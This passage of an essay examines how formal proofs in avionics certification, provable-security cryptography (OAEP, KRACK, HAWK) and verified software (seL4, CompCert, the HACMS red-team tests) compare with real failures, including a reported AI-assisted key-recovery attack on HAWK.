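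In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still thought this inadequate. In their paraphrase, which some people called a caricature, the standard required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate that probability, accepted an insufficient method. Other engineers defended the standard by citing their 1993 paper, arguing that nobody should demand an impossible demonstration. The defenders have a point, but they still need evidence that the objectives work, and it has to come from how often approved software fails.

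DO-178B allowed formal methods as an alternative that an applicant had to justify case by case. DO-178C, published in 2011, came with a supplement on them, DO-333. An applicant can now use a proof in place of some reviews and tests, but must do the following:

- show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false;
- state the assumptions behind each analysis and justify them;
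- if the proof is about source code, show that the property survives in the object code, the instructions that the compiler produces;
- qualify the tool, which means giving evidence that its output is reliable enough to replace the work it replaces.

The applicant must also check that the formal statement matches the original requirement, and must still run some tests on the real computer. Together, these rules address all four places where a claim can fail. They would have stopped SRI's claim about SIFT early, because DO-178C ties evidence to an identified version of the software and SRI had proved a different version.

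Airbus was using proofs before the supplement existed. For some A380 software it replaced tests of individual routines with proofs made in Caveat, a tool from France's atomic energy commission. In 2003 another French tool, Astrée, showed that the 132,000-line flight-control program of the A340 contained no run-time errors such as overflow or division by zero. These are narrow claims. Astrée would reject the faulty midpoint line in binary search, but it does not check whether the control laws fly the aircraft well. This narrowness probably helped make the proofs acceptable, since an authority can compare a proof about one routine with the tests it replaces.

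Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, began by requiring formal methods. Its Defence Standard 00-55, which set a stricter meaning of proof than VIPER's sellers had used, still required them for the most critical software when it became a full standard in 1997. In December 2004 the ministry replaced it with a new issue of Defence Standard 00-56, under which contractors must make a safety case but can choose their methods. Producing a proof is therefore no longer enough to comply, because the contractor must also argue that the proof supports the claim of safety. The drawback is that a contractor may now decide not to attempt a proof.

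### The 737 MAX and the dependent reviewer

Under DO-333, an official judges whether an assumption is justified, relying mostly on what the applicant has disclosed. The best-documented case of such a review going wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX, although it did not involve formal proof. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from one sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

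MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so a proof that the code met its requirements could have succeeded. The errors lay in the requirements and in an assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. A US House committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this finding.

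During development, Boeing also raised the most that MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not know about the change. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly, partly because information about it reached different groups in fragments.

Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the checking. In a 2016 company survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The FAA has long delegated work in this way, and it could hardly employ enough specialists to do without the arrangement. But an employee who finds a problem must report it against the employer's interest. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over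 who does the delegated work.

The SIFT reviewers also depended on the developer, since they had only SRI's documents and answers to work from. They did better partly because the sceptics among them had no stake in the project, and because NASA published SRI's answers where others could challenge them. A company with competitors will resist publishing that much, but an authority that knows which questions to ask can still demand the same answers in private.

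### Machine learning

DO-178C relies on engineers being able to trace each part of the code to the requirement it serves. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has adjusted during training, and according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), people can neither directly understand that design nor trace it to what the system is supposed to do. Manufacturers still want to use machine learning for jobs such as seeing through bad weather and predicting efficient flight paths, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

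The joint standard meant to fill the gap, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. A first ballot in spring 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish in June 2026. A late October 2026 copy of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Documents on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

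The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, with general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to what it calls advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. The FAA's plan, a 2024 roadmap, favours small steps, relies on industry standards and separates systems that stop learning before use from those that continue.

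The draft joint standard is just as cautious. Its first issue covers only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen, and developers may not use it for anything above level C, where a failure would be "major" but neither hazardous nor catastrophic. The job NASA had in mind for SIFT is therefore out of its reach. The limit also makes testing more useful. Airliner rules tolerate major failures at a rate of around 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the calculation above then gives about 460,000 failure-free hours for 99% confidence, which 100 simulators could complete in just over six months. (Software levels do not formally correspond to failure rates, so this is only a rough guide, and it assumes that the simulated flights resemble real ones.)

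Testing of this kind suits the draft's approach, since SAE International and EUROCAE write in their summary that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds". The summary relies on data quality, limits on how a model fits into the larger system, and a controlled development process, and does not mention formal proof. EASA has shown more interest in formal methods, and in 2023 it published a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using them as evidence about learned components. The study's example is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part. The regulators treat proof as one possible kind of evidence and do not require it.

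That is a reasonable place for it at present. Researchers can prove that a small network's output barely changes when its input changes slightly, and they have proved properties of collision-avoidance networks. A camera system that recognises runways is harder to verify because nobody has precisely defined which images show a runway. Proving that the system's answers are stable would not show that they are correct, since it could be consistently wrong.

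## "Provably secure" cryptography and its critics, from 1994

Cryptographers use the word "proof" for something weaker than what SRI set out to show about SIFT. They prove that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve. This kind of argument is called a *reduction*, and designers advertise schemes that have one as "provably secure". Nobody has proved outright that any public-key cipher is hard to break. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

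### How a reduction works and what it loses

RSA signatures are a simple example. The signer publishes a large number N and an exponent e, and keeps the factors of N secret. A signature on a message m is a number s such that sᵉ and H(m) leave the same remainder when divided by N, where H is a hash function that turns any message into a random-looking number. To forge a signature, an attacker apparently has to take an e-th root modulo N, and nobody knows how to do that for large N without the factors.

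The proof removes the word "apparently". Suppose that someone has a program that forges signatures, and wants the e-th root of a number y. They run the forger and play the parts of hash function and signer themselves:

1. When the forger asks for the hash of a message, they pick a random s and answer sᵉ. If the forger later asks for a signature on that message, they can give it s.
2. For one message, picked at random, they answer y instead.
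3. If the forger produces a signature on that message, the signature is the root of y.

The argument treats H as a *random oracle*, a perfectly random function that an attacker can use only by asking for its values, but real hash functions are fixed programs. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed artificial schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

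The second step also depends on a guess. A forger may compute 2⁶⁰ hashes, in which case the guess is right only once in 2⁶⁰ runs. If computing a root takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof rules out only forgers that need fewer than 2¹²⁸ / 2⁶⁰ = 2⁶⁸ steps, and a rich attacker could carry out that many. Cryptographers call a reduction *loose* when it leaves a gap like this between the two step counts, and *tight* when it leaves almost none.

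A loose proof does not mean that there is an attack on the scheme. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better proof for the same signatures, in which the loss depends on how many messages the victim signs. For 2³⁰ messages, his proof raises the guarantee for the unchanged scheme to about 2⁹⁸. But a designer who used the older proof to advertise 128 bits of "provable security" would have been claiming far more than it showed.

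### OAEP

In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway presented OAEP, a way of preparing, or padding, a message for encryption with RSA or a similar function. It became important four years later, when Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the padding then in common use. His attack needed roughly a million specially made ciphertexts and a server that revealed whether each one decrypted to something in the right format. The next version of the PKCS #1 standard introduced OAEP to stop such attacks, and people trusted OAEP because of its proof.

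In 2001 Victor Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* that the proof did not justify this trust. The proof covered only attackers who stop asking for decryptions before they see the encrypted message they want to read, while Bleichenbacher's attacker keeps asking afterwards.

OAEP adds a block of zeros to the message m and picks a random string r. With two hash functions G and H, it computes

> s = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r), and t = r ⊕ H(s),

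where ⊕ flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1, so that applying the same string twice changes nothing. It then encrypts s and t together with a function f that only the key's owner can undo. The receiver recovers s and t, then r, then m, and rejects the result if the zeros are missing.

Shoup imagined an f that leaves s readable and lets anyone flip chosen bits of t without learning t. Recovering t can still be hard, so the function meets the condition in the 1994 claim. The attack goes like this:

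- The attacker flips some message bits in s, using a pattern d, to get s′.
- The attacker flips the bits of t by H(s) ⊕ H(s′) to get t′.
- The receiver computes t′ ⊕ H(s′) = t ⊕ H(s) = r, the original random string.
- The zeros are intact, so the receiver accepts the ciphertext and returns m with the pattern d flipped. The attacker flips it back and has m.

Nobody uses such a function, and RSA is not one. Shoup's result means that no proof of the usual kind can cover every f that is hard to undo. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2004) gave a proof from a stronger assumption, that recovering s alone is hard. For RSA, this follows from the ordinary assumption, because anyone who can recover s can recover the rest. The repaired proof is valid but loose, because deriving one assumption from the other runs the attacker twice and roughly squares its chance of success, so one chance in a million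 becomes one in a trillion.

The standard therefore survived, though more by luck than by design, since the general argument for it had been wrong for seven years. A separate attack in 2001 recovered messages from implementations of OAEP that revealed which step of decryption had failed. The proofs assume that an attacker learns only that decryption failed.

### The quarrel over the phrase

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes reviewed several well-known results and concluded that the "theorem-proof paradigm of theoretical mathematics is of limited relevance" to cryptography. They accepted that some of the formal results agreed with common sense, but thought others led to confusing and misleading papers. Both men were established in the field; Koblitz had co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Menezes had helped design widely used protocols.

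OAEP and loose reductions were obvious examples for the critics, who also argued that definitions of security leave out what real attackers do. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes's overview of fifteen years of these papers, lists side channels and the padding in the web's encryption protocol among the cases where definitions were inadequate, and includes a section on the "provable security" of Bluetooth. Many definitions also consider only a single user. Suppose that 2⁴⁰ people have 128-bit keys and all encrypt the same known message. An attacker who tries random keys and compares each result with all the ciphertexts will find somebody's key after about 2⁸⁸ tries, whereas finding a particular person's key would take about 2¹²⁸.

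HMQV, a key-agreement protocol that Hugo Krawczyk published in 2005, is probably the case that best supports the critics. Krawczyk argued that its proof made it safe to skip a check on public keys that an older protocol, MQV, required. Menezes, a co-inventor of MQV, found an error in the proof and attacks that worked because the check was gone. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had warned in 1979 that people who believe in a proof remove safeguards.

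Goldreich replied in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such claims. He blamed them on philosophical mistakes and ignorance of the field. When Koblitz repeated the criticism in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society in 2007, Jonathan Katz and other cryptographers wrote letters of protest to the journal.

Defenders of provable security have a stronger case than their tone suggests. Reductions let analysts concentrate on a few problems instead of attacking every new scheme separately, and decades of failed attempts to break RSA count in favour of every scheme whose security reduces to it. A proof also requires a definition of security, which designers often lacked before the 1980s. Shoup could find the gap in OAEP only because cryptographers had stated exactly what an attacker may ask and when. On this view, cryptographers used the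 method to correct its own error, and the critics had shown only that some people apply it badly or read too much into it.

I don't see a large disagreement about the mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes did not deny that reductions are theorems, and Goldreich had himself shown what a random-oracle proof can miss. They disagreed about how much a buyer should infer from the word "provable". A buyer who isn't told the definition, the assumption and the loss in the reduction will usually infer too much.

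### Wi-Fi and TLS 1.3

In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that the handshake a device uses to join a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret and ensures that both ends agree on it. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, a "key reinstallation attack" on that handshake. The attack affected nearly every kind of Wi-Fi device.

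The handshake has four messages. After the third, the device installs the key, sends the fourth and starts encrypting, giving each packet a number. If the access point does not receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. An attacker can block the fourth message on purpose. When the third arrives again, the device reinstalls the same key and restarts its numbering. The cipher combines each packet with a string k computed from the key and the number, so two packets p and q with the same number get the same k:

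> (p ⊕ k) ⊕ (q ⊕ k) = p ⊕ q

An attacker who can guess p, perhaps because it is a routine request, can now read q.

The theorem holds even during the attack, because the key stays secret and the two ends still agree on it. The model did not cover when a device installs the key or what happens if it installs the key twice. Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates, but the proof had been public for twelve years and nobody had found in it a reason to check key installation.

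Researchers started earlier on TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic. Its engineers published drafts from 2014 and invited analysis. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues examined the tenth draft together with a proposed feature that let a client identify itself late in a connection. They found that an attacker could impersonate the client, and the engineers changed the design before publishing the standard in August 2018. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi published machine-checked models of a later draft in 2017.

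Flaws found at this stage were much easier to fix, since nobody had to update a device. But the models were still incomplete. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that if a device shared a key with another device and could act as both client and server, an attacker could trick it into opening a connection with itself. The earlier proofs had not covered that case.

### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. In its specification, *HAWK*, Bos, Bronchain and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can forge a signature can solve a problem called omSVP. The problem is, roughly, to find one more short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, after seeing many such vectors. They then disclose, with unusual frankness, that at HAWK's actual key sizes omSVP "can be efficiently solved". At those sizes, the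 theorem therefore shows only that a forger could solve a problem that is already easy. Avoiding this would have required larger keys. The designers instead used the proof to support the general design and set key sizes by studying the best known attacks.

The assumption had already needed repair. In *Cryptanalysis of Rank-2 Module-LIP with Symplectic Automorphisms* (2024), Luo, Jiang and colleagues found a symmetry that defeated omSVP as first defined, though it gave no attack on HAWK. The designers changed the definition to exclude this solution.

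Van Gent and Pulles then warned more specifically, in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), that an attacker who knew a further symmetry of the lattice could recover the secret key so much more easily that HAWK would lose half its bits of security. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) moved HAWK into the third round in May 2026, it named the scheme's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge. John Preuß Mattsson quoted NIST's words in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on its public forum.

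The missing symmetry turned up within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. The person directing the model was not an expert on lattices. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack. The secret key is a matrix B whose entries are polynomials in a symbol ζ, and the public key is computed from B. Replacing ζ with −ζ turns B into another matrix, τ(B). The attack looks for V = B⁻¹τ(B), which measures how much the replacement changes the key:

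1. V satisfies linear equations whose coefficients anyone can compute from the public key. Their whole-number solutions form a lattice with n dimensions, where earlier attacks had worked in 2n.
2. V is one of the shortest vectors in that lattice. For HAWK-512, where n is 512, there are 514 of these, and a quick test singles out V and −V.
3. V supplies the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed, and their method turns it into a working key.

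| Cost of recovering a key, in logic-gate operations | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designers' estimate | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁸⁸ |
| Attack, with a proved limit on the number of searches | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2¹⁸² |
| Attack, estimated by the designers' own method | about 2⁸¹ | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

Anthropic's statement that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half fits the last row better than the middle one. On either figure, the attack showed that the estimate of how long key recovery takes at the proposed parameter sizes was wrong. The reduction had never supported that estimate. The proof still holds, because an attacker who recovers the key can forge signatures and so solve omSVP, as the theorem requires. The assumption that key recovery takes exponential time also stands.

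HAWK-1024 now offers about the security that HAWK-512 was supposed to have, but its public key is 2,440 bytes instead of 1,024. HAWK's main attraction was being small and fast. The designers had known of the attack since June, and they withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it. On HAWK's website, they explain that doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive.

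Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of known tools. Some of those tools came from the designers, including Ludo Pulles and Léo Ducas. Ducas's algorithm finds the short vectors in the second step. Experts had not combined these tools in two years of review.

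Outsiders could check the result because Straznickas and Weis released a program that recovers keys for HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version, in a few hours on one server. The model's improved attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher would take far too long to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

The HAWK specification claims several extra security properties, which concern attackers who register public keys of their own making. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted this claim for HAWK as specified, because the reference program barely checks whether such a key is valid.

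A more recent case is harder to judge. On 2 December 2026 US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and said there was no immediate, widespread threat. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government will not say which algorithms are affected. Secrecy makes sense while systems are exposed, but until someone publishes the details, outsiders can't tell whether an assumption, a parameter or a proof has failed, or which other schemes to doubt.

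### Verified libraries and "verification theatre"

Even a sound scheme needs a program to carry it out. The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, an open-source library of cryptographic programs, and has formally verified many of its core modules. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's post-quantum protocol. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false statement about multiplication. Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" to mean the gap between what such projects claim and what they have verified.

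Bhargavan, Kobeissi's co-author on TLS 1.3 and a co-founder of Cryspen, replied a week after the paper's first version with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that verified libraries have bugs like any others, mostly in the unverified parts, and that users must also trust the compiler and the proof tools. His example was HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. In the nine years its 135,000 lines of generated code had run, the developers had twice found errors in the specifications, while users had more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In libcrux, he wrote, "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

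Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied the same day. Its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three bugs, one of which was hidden by a step that the proof's author had told the checker to accept without proof. A week later, in an update to another post, Symbolic Software (2026) added the false statement about multiplication, which was in the hand-written description of certain processor instructions that the proofs take as given. Anything follows from a false premise, so a checker that accepts one will also accept proofs of false results.

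Whether Bhargavan's sentence was wrong depends partly on what counts as "verified code". He had a defence if the term covers only the running program, because a mistake in a specification or an assumption need not make the program misbehave. But customers pay for a verified library because of the proof, and a proof that relies on a false statement gives no assurance even if the program happens to be right. Kobeissi therefore has the better argument on this question. Bhargavan has the better argument on the nine other bugs, which are evidence against the advertising more than the method.

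The two sides also argued over disclosure. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. Cryspen's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a security advisory dated 12 February, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems it lists. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post supporting Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories." By March, Cryspen had fixed two more faults in its signature code that Symbolic Software had reported.

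Kobeissi and Bhargavan disagree less about the remedy than their dispute suggests. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified library and found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed greatly in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they reran the proofs automatically. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen already reruns its proofs with every change and had begun making its documentation more exact. Better documentation would not settle Kobeissi's later complaint, in *Verification Facade* (2026), that hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's code into the proof checker's language, can change the code's meaning. Bhargavan had listed hax among the things that need careful review, and an error in it could affect even the modules that Cryspen has verified.

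## Verified software tested by outsiders, from 2009

Verified libraries such as Cryspen's belong to a revival of program proof that few people expected in the mid-1990s. Even Tony Hoare (1996), whose logical rules had helped to start the field, said in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, a talk to a formal methods conference, that program correctness had turned out to be a "far less serious" problem than predicted. He cited MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths linked to computers, in which software errors explained only ten or so, mostly through wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

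Hoare gave the credit to ordinary engineering, such as design reviews, planned tests, redundant checks and years of fixing bugs. Programmers used ideas from theory every day but seldom proved anything. He compared bugs to mosquitoes to explain why the remaining ones did so little harm: people swat the few that bite at once, and most hardly ever bite. If users report 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would not recur for 5,000 years, the program contains roughly 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. Fixing every reported one for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them. Hoare concluded that at some point it is better to leave them alone.

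This works only if customers use a program in much the same way every day. But an attacker can look for one of the 500,000 rare errors and trigger it on purpose. Andrew Appel, a verification researcher at Princeton, says in Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) that his field had not fully understood this until the internet exposed software to every hacker.

### seL4

The seL4 microkernel, whose list of assumptions came up in the first section, probably did the most to revive the claim of proof. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that they had used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the kernel's 8,700 lines of C correct. Most of them worked at NICTA, an Australian research institute, or the University of New South Wales.

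They proved that the C code never does anything that an abstract specification of the kernel forbids. The proof goes through an intermediate design, and each of its two steps relies on a rule for matching the states of the more detailed description with those of the more abstract one:

> If state s matches abstract state σ, and the detailed version can go from s to s′, then the abstract version can go from σ to some σ′ that matches s′.

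A kernel that starts in a matching state therefore always stays in one. In the model, user programs can change their own memory in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

The specification deliberately leaves some choices open. According to Klein and colleagues' conference slides, the kernel may respond to a scheduling request by running any active task or by idling. Read literally, this part of the specification permits a kernel that idles forever, which would be as useless as the programs in Gerhart and Yelowitz's table. People would soon notice that problem, but other gaps might be harder to notice. The paper acknowledges that the proof "does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects".

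Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Even counting only the 11, the team verified about 3.6 lines per working day, still within the range of two to six that people estimated in the 1980s. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. De Millo and colleagues had imagined a ratio of about 66. By 2017 the seL4 proof had grown to about 480,000 lines, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines.

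Klein and colleagues argued that the verification was cheap. In their slides, they put the project's cost at $6 million, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation at the second-highest assurance level would have cost $87 million by a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line. Testing and early use, mostly in student projects, had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and verification revealed another 144. None of the 144 was a deep flaw in an algorithm, because the first step of the proof had already exposed such flaws in the design.

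The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the management of the processor's caches, and 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel all worked correctly. *The Proof*, an archived page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, explains that if these assumptions hold, the kernel has no buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), no memory leaks, and no arithmetic overflows of the kind that broke binary search. The group later extended the proof to the compiled program, so users on some platforms no longer have to trust the compiler, and proved that the kernel protects data from unauthorised reading and changes.

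The group also acknowledges on the page that one part of its argument is weaker. The proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and the group justified this assumption by proving conditions that it had chosen itself. Isabelle could not check that the list of conditions was complete, so the group tells readers, "you have to trust us". Elsewhere, Trustworthy Systems explains that every call to the kernel finishes, but that a bad device driver can still freeze the whole machine.

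### From "conditions apply" to "unhackable"

The paper lists its main assumptions in the third sentence of its abstract. The conference slides began with "0 bugs" and an asterisk pointing to the note "conditions apply". A later slide listed what the proof did not imply, including "zero bugs from expectation to physical world".

The researchers' own university dropped the proof's assumptions within months, before any journalist had a chance to. UNSW's *Code breakthrough delivers safer computing* (2009) announced that the seL4 kernel was "100 per cent bug-free and therefore immune to crashes and failures", without mentioning any assumptions, and quoted Gernot Heiser, one of the paper's authors, calling it "provably fault free". Six years later, The Hacker News' *Can you name which Operating System is most Secure?* (2015) called seL4 an "unhackable bug-free MicroKernel" and wrongly described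 it as a Linux kernel.

The project has since become more careful. Its white paper describes seL4 as "bug free", in a very strong sense, with respect to its specification. Andronick, one of the original authors, gave a talk titled *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that shows a crossed-out arrow from "Verified" to "0 bugs". Heiser told Lifehacker Australia that no system is unhackable.

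The wider press has changed less. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, from about 2025, reports that formal methods "eliminate the need for debugging". This is an odd claim, since formal verification found 144 bugs in seL4's C code alone. The security expert Schneier (2019), in *Unhackable Cryptography?*, objected to similar language in a Quanta article about EverCrypt, a verified cryptographic library, but found the project's own page "more measured and accurate".

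### The helicopter and its red team

Quanta's 2016 headline referred to an unmanned helicopter. The article said key parts of the helicopter's computer system were "unhackable with existing technology", but it also quoted Jeannette Wing of Microsoft, who called it ridiculous to claim that an entire system is correct down to the circuits.

The helicopter, Boeing's Little Bird, was part of a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. A "red team" of professional hackers attacked several vehicles before and after other teams rebuilt their software. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe the main tests of the aircraft:

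| When | What the red team was given | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | Six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and source code | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle; the team took over a small quadcopter in flight |
| After phase 1 | Six weeks with the documents and source code of the rebuilt quadcopter; wireless attacks only | The team did not break in |
| After phase 2 | The same for the quadcopter and Little Bird, plus full control of a Linux system on board | The team did not break in remotely, and could not get out of the Linux system or disrupt the flight |

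The quadcopter had one processor that controlled the flight and another, the mission computer, that communicated with the ground station and directed flight plans. seL4 divided the mission computer into two partitions, with the verified security-critical code in one and Linux, running a camera program, in the other. In the last and most demanding test, the red team attacked from inside the Linux partition while the quadcopter was flying. The team destroyed the camera program, but everything needed for flight kept working. Fisher, the programme's first manager, told Quanta Magazine that this was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check".

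In August 2017, Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the aircraft work, went further, saying the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker" (Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). A month later, *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report by the red team's leader, Draper Laboratory, praised "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but added that vulnerabilities remained in the final systems.

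Some weaknesses came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, and the red team could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. Of the four places where a claim can fail, the aircraft's failure looks like a wrong property and the vehicle's looks like a wrong model. Other weaknesses were in communications, because the programme had early on ruled many aspects of communications security out of scope. Engineers who were not experts in the tools also sometimes believed they were getting stronger guarantees than the tools provided.

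These findings don't contradict the theorem about partitions, and Draper called the advances "revolutionary". But Cofer's sentence was about whole systems and all attackers, while the proofs covered only stated properties of certain components, and much of the software on the vehicles had no proof. Cofer (2018) describes the red team's members as "friendly adversaries" who reported problems so that the builders could fix them before the next round, and Draper credits this process with removing many vulnerabilities. Fisher and colleagues leave out most of that history in their account of failed break-ins.

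DARPA later invited anyone at DEF CON, a hacking convention, to try to take over the quadcopter, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine nobody succeeded. This adds a little evidence, but a few days at a convention is a much weaker test than six weeks with the source code.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

DARPA funded HACMS partly because two earlier projects, seL4 and CompCert, suggested that it could work. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA wrote and proved correct in about three person-years. Its theorem is that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program specifies. Compilers are well suited to proof because this property is short to state and because their work can be split into separate passes. CompCert has more than ten, each with its own proof.

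In 2011 John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The generated programs avoid everything the C standard leaves undefined, so each must give the same result with every correct compiler. Each program ends by printing a number computed from its variables. If the number differs between compilers, at least one compiler has translated the program incorrectly.

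Regehr's group reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert, whose bugs were in different places from those in the other compilers. Some were in its front end, which reads the C program and had no proof at the time. Others came from its model of the processor. On PowerPC chips, for example, an instruction that reserves stack memory has 16 bits for the size, so it can reserve at most 32,768 bytes. The model omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected it, so the mistake did no harm.

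The group found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle that it had found in every other compiler it tested. Fisher and colleagues quote the group's result that CompCert was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find "wrong-code errors", cases where the compiled program runs but does the wrong thing. The group had spent about six years of processor time looking. Leroy's team later fixed the front end and verified it too.

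This is the best evidence in the section that proof makes a difference, because the verified and unverified compilers were given the same test. The comparison is imperfect because CompCert does fewer optimisations than its rivals, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong. Even so, its programs run only about 12 percent slower than those from the widely used compiler GCC at a normal setting.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

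Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington did a similar study of distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store the same data. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they reviewed and tested three research systems with machine-checked proofs: Microsoft's IronFleet, MIT's Chapar, and their own university's Verdi. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers.

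None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another, which had been the hard part to prove. Sorted by place of failure, they look like this:

- **Wrong model or false assumption (11 bugs).** These were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. One proof assumed that a network message never arrives twice, for example, but real networks sometimes deliver duplicates, which could make the stored data inconsistent.
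- **Wrong property or faulty checker (the other 5).** Some specifications were incomplete or wrong, and some of the verification tools were faulty. In one case a tool could report success after the prover had crashed.

As with binary search, the duplicate messages count as either a wrong model or a false assumption, depending on whether anyone had written the condition down.

Fonseca and colleagues examined early research prototypes, so their bug count is weak evidence about commercial products. The pattern of bugs is more useful, and they used it to build a testing tool aimed at these boundaries. The tool could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

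### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of hardware flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that showed how many proofs could share one mistaken picture of the processor. To save time, modern processors guess which way a program will go next and start on the work before they know whether the guess was right. If it was wrong, they discard the results. Consider a line that checks a position x before using it:

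> if x < length, then read table[data[x] × 4096]

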